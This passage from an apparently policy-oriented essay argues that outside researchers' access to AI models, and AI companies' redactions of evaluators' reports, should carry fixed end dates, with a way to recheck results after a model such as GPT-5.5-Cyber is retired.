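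End dates are easier to defend, since they limit how long a forgotten account or a former employee's password remains useful. The Pentagon removes people from a compartment when they no longer need it, and research projects can follow the same principle. Apollo's four months of access is an example. The cyber and biology programs rely instead on the company's power to withdraw access at any time, which is worse for both sides. Researchers cannot plan around access that may end tomorrow, and the company has to notice that a project has finished before it can close the account.

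A fixed end date for access can also cut research short. Scientists often find mistakes after a project ends, when a referee asks for another test or someone fails to repeat the result. By then the model may be gone; OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027. Researchers should therefore be able to return briefly to the same model to check a published result or, if the company has retired it, ask the company's staff to run the check.

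The company's redactions should have end dates too. A detail about a model's architecture may be worth protecting in the month the model is released but have very little value three years later, when rivals have moved on. Most of the wartime patent secrecy orders lapsed in much the same way, on a set date unless an agency asked to keep them. After two years, a company could similarly restore the passages it had removed from an evaluator's report, except those it could still justify withholding.
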